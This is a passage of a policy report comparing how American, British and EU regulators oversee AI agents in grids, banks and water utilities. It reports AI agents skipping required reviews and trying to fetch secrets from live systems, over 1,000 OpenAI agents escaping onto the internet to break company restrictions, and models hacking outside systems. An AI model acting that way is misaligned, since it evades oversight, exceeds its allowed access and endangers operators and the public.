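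Other rules already cover some accidental failures. Banks must tell their supervisor within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred, which can include a failed software upgrade. Electricity companies must report large losses of power whatever the cause. Small water utilities have no comparable federal duty to report a computer failure unless the failure affects the safety of the water.

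Once CIRCIA is in force, CISA will be able to ask the Justice Department to sue an organisation that ignores its subpoenas. The draft would also require organisations to keep records of an incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These powers cover only information, so CISA could learn that an intruder had used a utility's AI agent to stop its pumps, but it could not order the utility to remove the agent.

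### One AI agent at three operators

Suppose a software company sells an AI agent that reads alarms and acts on them. A control centre for the high-voltage grid lets it open circuit breakers, a national bank lets it freeze suspicious payments, and a water utility serving 2,500 people lets it run the pumps. The company then updates the model on its own servers, and the new version misreads certain alarms.

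At the control centre, the agent could harm the grid within 15 minutes, so the CIP standards apply to the systems it runs on. Auditors from NERC's regional partner can ask who approved the agent's access and how the centre manages changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. If they find an immediate threat to the grid, they can issue a remedial action directive, which could require the centre to disconnect the agent. A violation can lead to a fine. But if the update left the recorded baseline unchanged, the centre might argue it had followed the standard, and the auditors would have to rely on another requirement.

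OCC examiners can ask to see how the bank's staff tested the agent, although the 2026 guidance on models does not cover the agent. They may also be able to examine the software company. If the agent freezes the wages of thousands of customers, the bank may have to notify the OCC within 36 hours. The OCC can press the bank to suspend the agent and, if the bank refuses, start proceedings for a cease-and-desist order. It can also seek a fine, but faulty software would not justify one unless the OCC showed an unsafe practice or a violation of law.

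A state inspector may visit the water utility once in three years, and federal rules do not require the inspector to ask about the agent. The utility is too small for the 2018 law on risk assessments, and it would have fallen below the size limit for water systems in CISA's draft reporting rule. When the agent stops the pumps, the tank runs dry in six hours. Low pressure can let dirty water into the pipes, so the state can tell people to boil their water and order the utility to restore a safe supply. The EPA can step in if the danger to health is imminent and the state does not act. The state or the EPA could fine the utility for breaking drinking-water rules, but probably not for installing the agent.

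| Question | Grid control centre | National bank | Small water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the agent before it causes harm? | NERC's regional partner, NERC and FERC | OCC | The state or the EPA can inspect the plant, but no federal rule requires a check of the agent |
| Who can order it switched off? | NERC's regional partner, in an immediate threat to the grid | OCC, through an enforcement order | The state or the EPA, if it endangers drinking water |
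| Who can impose a fine, and for what? | NERC's regional partner or FERC, for breaking a reliability standard | OCC, for an unsafe practice or a broken law | The state or the EPA, for breaking drinking-water law |
| Must the operator report an accidental failure? | Yes, if it causes a large loss of power | Yes, if it seriously disrupts the bank | Only if it affects the safety of the water |
| Would CIRCIA apply to an attack through the agent? | Probably | Probably | Probably not, because of the utility's size |

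State law could change the entries in the last column. A state can set its own security standards for water utilities, and a few have started to. A utility's insurer or lender might also insist on a test that no regulator requires.

None of these regulators could easily make the software company withdraw the faulty version from all three customers. The OCC could examine the company's service to the bank, but it has no responsibility for pumps or circuit breakers. NERC could warn other grid companies, and CISA could publish an alert for every sector. The water utility would still have to read the alert, work out that it used the same model, and decide for itself to switch the agent off.

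## How Britain and the European Union divide the work

Britain, like the United States, leaves AI to the regulators of each industry, so it would find it just as hard to withdraw a faulty AI agent from a grid, a bank and a waterworks at once. The European Union (EU) has a law on AI products themselves that lets a national authority order a maker to take a dangerous product off the market. But the law's duties for AI in infrastructure do not start until 2 December 2027.

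### Five principles and no new law

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government decided against a new AI law or a single AI regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own industries: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to challenge harmful decisions. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to pass a law later requiring regulators to consider them, but have not done so.

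In February 2024 ministers asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. Most replied that their existing powers covered AI.

- **Energy.** Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity, published guidance in May 2025 on governing AI, judging its risks and training staff. The guidance is voluntary, but Ofgem can still enforce a company's licence if its AI causes a breach.
- **Nuclear power.** The Office for Nuclear Regulation makes each plant's owner show in a written safety case that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. An owner who wants to use AI has to make that case for the AI too. The office has no separate AI standard.
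- **Finance.** The Bank of England's principles on model risk, in force since May 2024, define a model broadly enough to include one that produces text. A chatbot could therefore count as a model in London, while the American guidance of 2026 excludes it. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, has declined to write AI rules because the technology changes so quickly.
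- **Communications.** Ofcom publishes a yearly statement of its work on AI. Its firmest power comes from a 2021 law on telecoms security, under which it can fine a network company up to 10 per cent of its turnover, whether or not AI caused the weakness.

### A tester without powers

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI studies whether frontier models could help people build weapons or break into computers, and it ran the simulated attacks that Mythos and the Astra models completed. It tests models by agreement with their developers. It cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone, and it does not certify models as safe.

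Its influence depends on access and ministers' attention. In late November 2026 it briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks of AI, and he asked it to publish the letter. He also offered its help to developers and other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The latest budget added £500 million for projects that include testing frontier AI and protecting hospitals and councils.

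Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The government now argues that Britain should not do this alone. When the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, suggested in December that developers should have to allow independent tests, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds replied that Britain could lose access to American and Chinese models if it made this a legal requirement. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* also reports that Liam Byrne, who chairs the parliamentary business committee, wants dedicated AI safety laws.

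Reynolds's argument is stronger for a small market than for a large one, and it is about model developers. It is not a reason to avoid regulating British grid or water companies, which can't leave the country.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Those companies already have binding duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure must take proportionate steps to protect their computers and report serious disruption. According to the official *Summary of the Bill*, a government review in 2020 found that the regulations were raising standards but that regulators applied them inconsistently across sectors.

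The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 to update these regulations. It would bring more companies under them. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* lists three groups:

- data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner;
- medium and large companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, which the Information Commissioner's Office would regulate;
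- companies that can remotely control at least 300 megawatts of demand from household appliances.

An AI program that schedules car charging could fall into the last group. At 7 kilowatts each, about 43,000 home chargers draw 300 megawatts. A program that switched them all on or off at once could disturb the grid much as the Virginia data centres did.

Regulators could also designate a company as a "critical supplier", for example because many utilities use its software, and regulate it directly. An operator would have to send a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72. Felix, in *Building a resilient nation*, gives the maximum fine as £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

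In August, ministers proposed adding to the Bill a power to make essential services stop using technology from suppliers that threaten national security, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). On 19 October they tabled a clause on AI, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Consultation and more detailed regulations would follow.

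Critics disagree about the AI clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, considers it too weak. The clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, but he objects that a company that never oversaw its agents cannot lose oversight of them.

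Miller is chief technology officer of HelmGuard, a security firm that found its own agents skipping required reviews and, once, trying to fetch secrets from live systems. Because the firm's defences stopped that attempt before it caused an incident, the firm would not have had to report it under the Bill, although such near misses are the best early warning. The government had said on 12 October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

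When Chi Onwurah, an MP, asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with one. Neither critic can be sure what the clause will cover until the detailed regulations exist.

The Bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026. MPs were voting on the House of Lords' changes on 24 November, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). A week later, Downing Street promised another amendment that would commit ministers to reviewing whether the rules should also cover government services. An attack that Burnham called AI-enabled had just exposed that omission by hitting the Department for Work and Pensions. In *Expert Commentary* (2026), NCC Group expects the Bill to become law in early 2027, and many of its duties will start later.

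A ban on ransom payments by infrastructure operators will come separately, in a National Security Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*.

### How the EU's AI Act treats infrastructure

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI products based on their intended use. Its "high-risk" uses include serving as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

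A safety component protects people, property or equipment, or endangers them if it fails. The Act's explanatory text gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A program that opens a breaker to protect an overloaded power line would probably count, but one that predicts electricity sales would not. The text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so an agent that reboots an industrial process when it detects a possible intruder might fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a mistaken reboot could interrupt the water supply.

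The company that develops a high-risk product and sells it under its own name has most of the duties. Before the sale, it must:

1. identify the product's risks and reduce them;
2. check that the training data suits the intended use;
3. design the product so that it keeps logs and a person can override or stop it;
4. test its accuracy and security, and state the accuracy in the instructions;
5. assess whether it meets the Act, sign a declaration and register it.

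For infrastructure products, the company normally makes this assessment itself, without an outside inspector. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial change, unless it planned for that change in the original. Repeating the assessment would catch some of the unannounced model updates that American grid standards can miss.

The operator must follow the instructions, assign trained people to supervise the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell the supplier and the authorities about serious incidents.

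Each member state appoints a market surveillance authority to enforce these rules. The authority can demand documents, test products and order companies to correct or withdraw them. Fines for breaking the duties for high-risk AI reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that Italy has also had criminal penalties since 30 September 2026 for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI.

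These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery or medical devices. Systems on the market before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A utility that buys its AI in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without the Act's protections.

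### The AI Office and the most powerful models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models with "systemic risk" have had to test them, reduce serious dangers, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of President Biden's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk.

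A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. It names four risks they must always assess: help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks, including attacks on infrastructure; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Developers set levels of risk in advance, decide which they will accept, and send the results to the Commission's AI Office before they release the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in another way that it complies.

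The AI Office gained its full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. AISI has none of these powers, and President Trump's June order gives American agencies no comparable ones. The European rules also cover biological weapons, which the order leaves out.

The developers still run most of the tests and choose their own limits on acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues scored company safety frameworks in 2025, and the results suggest that the AI Office will have to press for more precise ones.

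### Three other European laws

Three laws from 2022 regulate the operators of infrastructure whether or not they use AI.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, on network security | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, water, health and transport | Manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers; report a serious incident within 24 hours, with more detail within 72 |
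| CER, on the resilience of critical entities | Operators that each country identifies in 11 sectors | Prepare for storms, sabotage, terrorism and other hazards; report serious disruption within 24 hours |
| DORA, on finance | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Test computer systems, control suppliers and report major computer incidents |

Among the EU laws, CER leaves cybersecurity to NIS2, and financial firms follow DORA's rules on computer risk instead of NIS2's. The AI Act adds duties for the AI product. It adds little for an agent that freezes suspicious payments, because its infrastructure category does not include banking and its credit scoring rules exempt fraud detection. DORA would cover the agent as part of the bank's computer systems.

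DORA also lets European authorities directly oversee important suppliers to the financial sector. In November 2025 they designated 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain has had a similar power since January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

A fourth law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act applies to British and American manufacturers who sell in the EU, but generally not to standalone cloud services. Its main security requirements start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for infrastructure begin.

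### One grid product in Britain and Italy

Suppose a software company uses another company's frontier model to build an agent that reads alarms and opens circuit breakers to protect overloaded lines. Grid operators in Britain and Italy both buy the agent in early 2028. Assume the British Bill has by then become law in its present form.

In Britain, AISI may have tested the underlying model, if its developer agreed. No authority has to check the agent before the sale. Once the grid operator installs it, Ofgem and the energy department can ask how the operator controls the risk to its network, and can order improvements. They could also designate the software company as a critical supplier. If the company manages the operator's computers remotely, the Information Commissioner's Office may regulate it too.

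In Italy, the AI Office supervises the developer of the underlying model. The software company has to assess its own agent and register it before the sale. Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) can then inspect the agent under the AI Act and also supervises the grid operator's security under NIS2. The energy ministry checks the operator's plans for storms and sabotage under CER.

Then the company updates the agent, which misreads an alarm and blacks out a city for four hours. The British operator reports the failure to its energy regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. The 2018 regulations do not limit incidents to attacks, so an accident like this can count, which it could not under the American draft rule. The Italian operator reports to ACN's incident response team.

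The software company may also have to report to ACN under the AI Act. The deadline is two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Lawyers could argue that a four-hour blackout is reversible, but if it caused deaths or serious damage to property, the company would still have to report it by a later deadline.

| Step | Britain | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the underlying model | AISI, if the developer agrees | AI Office, with legal powers |
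| Check the agent before sale | Nobody | The software company; ACN can review its work |
| Supervise the grid operator | Ofgem and the energy department | ACN on cybersecurity; the energy ministry on other hazards |
| Supervise the software company | Ofgem and the energy department, if they designate it; the Information Commissioner's Office, if it manages the operator's computers | ACN |
| Receive the operator's report | Energy regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre | ACN's response team |
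| Withdraw the agent from every customer | No authority with a clear general power | ACN in Italy; other member states normally follow |

The difference matters most for small operators. A village waterworks in Italy may be too small for NIS2, but the AI Act's duties would still apply to the company that sold it a pump-control agent, because those duties depend on the product's purpose, not the customer's size. The British regulations cover water suppliers that serve at least 200,000 people. That threshold excludes fewer people than it would in America, because large regional companies supply most British towns.

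### Whether the regulators can do the work

Twelve regulators oversee Britain's network-security rules. In a Commons committee in February 2026, one speaker complained that regulators in the sector "lack the resources, the teeth and sometimes even the will" to enforce them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). The Bill partly addresses this complaint. ADS Group's *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations* explains that regulators could recover the full cost of this work from the companies they supervise, and that the Technology Secretary would push them towards a common approach. Even with this funding, regulators will not quickly gain inspectors who understand both industrial equipment and AI.

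In 2024 the British government gave regulators £10 million to build up their AI skills, which the Commons science committee called clearly insufficient. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee accused the financial authorities of a "wait and see" approach and asked them to run stress tests for AI failures.

Later criticism has been broader. A House of Lords committee found in November that the government appeared complacent about possible disasters, and 51 per cent of MPs in an NCC Group survey thought the country was failing to keep pace with cyber threats. ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* reports both. NCC Group sells security services, and its survey is better evidence of MPs' concern than of the country's readiness.

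The EU has more law than Britain but has been slow to put it into practice. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their AI authorities. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline for writing NIS2 into national law, the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully done so. The Commission missed its own deadline of February 2026 for guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk. The AI Office had about 125 employees in 2025 for all its work, which includes promoting European AI and policing the largest developers.

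The technical standards, which turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can test, were also late. Companies argued that they could not reasonably comply without them, and the Commission gave this as its main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Consumer and digital-rights groups replied that the postponement rewarded lateness and left people unprotected. Inspectors would have had trouble enforcing the duties in August 2026 without the standards, but the 16 extra months coincide with the fastest growth yet in AI capabilities. The Cyber Resilience Act may face the same problem, because its standards are not ready either, according to Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*.

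Companies' other main complaint is that they have to report the same incident several times. If an attacker used a flaw in the grid agent to black out an Italian city and steal customers' records, the software company could have to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, and the operator under NIS2 and data-protection law. Each report has its own form and definition of a serious incident. A company that also works in Britain would have to follow the 2018 regulations too. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) describes security chiefs managing both regimes at once.

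European lawmakers anticipated some of this overlap. A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements generally also meets the AI Act's, and the AI Act requires companies with equivalent reporting duties under other laws to report fewer types of incident. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a single website where a company could file one report for several laws. This would reduce paperwork but would not by itself align the laws' definitions.

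Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is narrower than the EU's NIS2 directive and less prescriptive about what companies must do, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. That spares companies some work but leaves them less certain about what will satisfy a regulator. According to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, later regulations and guidance are expected to set the security requirements and reporting thresholds and define a critical supplier.

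## Sector regulators, a single AI agency or duties on developers: the arguments

Britain relies on each industry's regulators, and the EU also places legal duties on the companies that make AI. Americans are still debating both approaches, along with a single federal AI agency and voluntary cooperation, which is the Trump administration's policy towards developers of frontier models.

### Leaving AI to sector regulators

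On 1 and 2 September 2026 the G20 countries endorsed the Carolina Principles, which the Trump administration had promoted. According to Forkast, a news site, the principles advise governments to apply existing sector rules instead of creating new AI regulators. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". The White House had taken the same position in its March 2026 proposals for a national AI law, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

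The main argument for sector regulators is that the harm from a mistake depends on the equipment. Suppose an AI agent misreads one alarm in 1,000. A grid control centre with 20 alarms a day can expect about seven wrong actions a year, any of which could open a circuit breaker before staff can react. A waterworks with two alarms a day can expect less than one a year, and its staff may have hours to notice. Judging whether that error rate is acceptable therefore requires knowledge of the site as well as test results for the model.

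Sector regulators already have legal powers, though these are much stronger in banking and electricity than in water. Few sector regulators can test a frontier model, and most have no authority over the company that built it.

Congress could strengthen the weakest regulators without creating a new one. For example, it could pass the proposal for a water-sector standards body modelled on the electricity industry's. That would help waterworks but would not give anyone the job of testing AI models.

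### One agency for every sector

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under their bill, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor frontier models throughout their lives, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and enforce a ban on superintelligence. Advanced AI development would pause until the department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the ban could face the "corporate death penalty", and a person up to 20 years in prison.

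A central agency could test each model once on behalf of all sectors. If ten American regulators each spent five months building a simulated network, as Britain's AI Security Institute did, they would do 50 months of work in total and compete for the same few specialists. The agency could also deal with dangers that belong to no single sector, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

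U.S. senators have proposed smaller versions. In the previous Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* would have created a safety review office in the Department of Commerce. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would put a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers could not release an advanced system without complying, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. According to Congress Docket, which summarises legislation, the bill would count a threat to critical infrastructure as an "adverse AI incident". The Department of Energy already employs experts on nuclear weapons and the grid, so this version would partly avoid the problem of testers who don't know the equipment.

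That problem is more serious for the Sanders–Casar department. The summary gives it no task concerning how operators use AI, and the department might never learn of a small program that schedules pumps, so it would still need the sector regulators.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is also a problem because it covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best models of 2026 arguably meet this definition already, so the department might have to begin by destroying products that software companies and utilities use to find security flaws.

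The sponsors of the proposed ban on artificial superintelligence think the danger justifies drastic measures. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites a July disclosure that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the incident. Casar said advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

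A single agency would also be a single point of failure. A president who disliked the new department could weaken AI oversight in every sector at once by cutting its staff, as happened at CISA. The bill has not become law, and when its sponsors announced it, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that support for it in Congress was unclear.

### What three states require of developers

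Duties on developers take effect before a model reaches any sector. If a developer removes a dangerous ability before release, every bank, hospital and waterworks benefits, including those with weak regulators.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all take this approach. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, saying that government had responded to each by building safeguards rather than banning it or leaving it alone, the Daily Herald reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 and said Congress and the president should be passing something similar, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI has also proposed a federal law based on the state ones,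 an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

The three statutes share a definition of catastrophic risk, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

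- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, much as researchers do when they measure uplift.

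The definition also leaves out much of the danger to infrastructure. The French refrigerator attacks did far less than $1 billion of damage, so a similar attack would not count even if an AI agent carried it out alone, unless it also hurt enough people. A hacker who closely directed a model while blacking out a city might fall outside the definition, because the model would have had human oversight. A pump-scheduling program that emptied a tank by mistake would not be a frontier model. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was President Biden's old threshold.

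Most of the duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report critical safety incidents. These incidents include catastrophic harm, injuries caused by a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

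| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| State body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
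| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

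The deadlines start only when the developer notices a problem. If a company took two weeks to notice, as OpenAI did, California might not hear about the incident until 29 days after it began, and New York and Illinois might not hear until 17 days after. Officials may pass the reports to other agencies, but none of the three laws requires them to warn the EPA or a utility.

The laws also let developers decide how safe a model has to be. Akerman, a law firm, compares SB 315 to securities law because it makes companies disclose information but does not let Illinois decide which models are good or bad. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues had already found many frameworks vague in 2025. Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. Illinois's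 auditors will be able to check whether a company followed its framework, but not whether the framework was strict enough.

State officials would also struggle to enforce these duties against the maker of a foreign open-weight model, so utilities need good defences even if American companies behave carefully.

### The federal effort to limit state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI separately. He told the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Department of Commerce to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. Trump also ordered his advisers to draft a national law that would override state ones, except on subjects such as child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI.

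Only Congress can override state AI laws, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) points out; a president can't do so by executive order. Congress has so far refused. The Senate rejected one broad proposal 99 to 1, and supporters failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right research group, summed up the main objection as "you can't preempt something with nothing".

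Supporters of a single national standard argue that developers sell the same model everywhere, so conflicting state rules add costs without adding safety. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warns of a "patchwork that could disrupt innovation". Her argument is stronger for state laws on hiring, privacy and deepfakes, which vary widely, than for the three frontier laws. New York amended its act to bring it closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

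The executive order has had limited results. The Justice Department formed its task force in January 2026, but the Commerce list stalled. In July the Federal Trade Commission claimed in a proposed policy statement that federal rules could override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such authority. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original, so the pressure may have worked there. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these disputes and notes that none of the main federal attempts had become a statute by late November.

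The most serious proposals in Congress come from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) outlines their June draft, which would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but let them regulate how people use it. A state could still require waterworks to test a pump-control agent. In return, large developers would need an independent audit every six months and could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. The draft would also give NIST's testing centre, CAISI, a legal basis and $300 million over three years.

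Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. In November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in force. Democrats will control the House from January, which improves her version's prospects.

### Voluntary cooperation and the September accord

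Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. Officials finished the framework for reviewing frontier models within the 60 days that Trump's June order allowed, while the electricity industry took nearly two years to move from studying data-centre failures to filing binding standards. Companies may also be more willing to show officials an unreleased model or an unfixed flaw if they don't expect to be punished for it.

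The administration rejects licences mainly because of competition with China. Trump postponed an earlier version of the order in May, saying he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to America's lead. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against that version. Licensing delays could also hurt defenders. If open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, a six-month review could use up the time in which banks and utilities would have had better tools than most attackers.

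The administration was less firm in May, when Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared a possible review of new models to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

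1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole process.

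The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that the measures might eventually become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but acknowledged that nobody could enforce it in court, according to the Financial Express article *Trump renames AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*.

Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start". Basu (2026) quotes both men in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* and cites a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor and an independent board committee could help with that problem, if executives give them enough information and act on what they find.

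Companies can also decline to join the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. The White House briefed large developers on its review framework in early August but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* warned that companies left out of the briefing would find it hard to decide whether to take part, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework.

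Critics of the June order disagree about whether it is too weak or too strong. Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Thierer fears that officials will use a supposedly voluntary process to control companies without the limits that a law would set. Both could be right, because an informal arrangement may fail to restrain a powerful company but still let officials pressure a smaller one.

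### Where the positions really part

People who think the danger lies mainly in the model tend to favour a central agency or duties on developers, while those who think it lies in how operators use AI tend to favour sector regulators. The evidence supports each view for different dangers. The ability to find software flaws or explain virology comes with the model, but the danger from a pump program depends on where the utility installed it and what it can control.

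A second disagreement is whether companies will cooperate when it costs them money. They have sometimes shown restraint, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos from the public. But California's legislature found that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across the industry. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which is tied to a law, but later signed the White House accord, which nobody can enforce.

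Fines may not change this much. Suppose a developer's own framework requires it to fix a danger before releasing a model, and the 30-day delay would cost $50 million. Ignoring the accord would carry no legal penalty. A first violation in New York would cost at most $1 million, and one violation lasting 30 days under the Obernolte–Trahan draft would cost up to $30 million. Releasing the model on time would be cheaper in every case, leaving aside lawsuits and lost customers. A regulator that could block the release would not have to rely on the size of the fine.

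The practical obstacle to all the proposals that involve government testing is finding people with the right skills. Ten regulators that each hired 20 specialists in frontier models would need 200 people, while a central team of 40, with two more people at each regulator to interpret its results, would need 60. Britain's institute shows that a government can build such a team. The $300 million in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would give CAISI an average of $100 million a year, and New York and Illinois will charge developers for the cost of running their laws. Money alone would not give a central team experience of pumps, turbines or hospitals, which is a good reason to leave decisions about using AI in those settings to the sector regulators.

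### Which combinations are compatible

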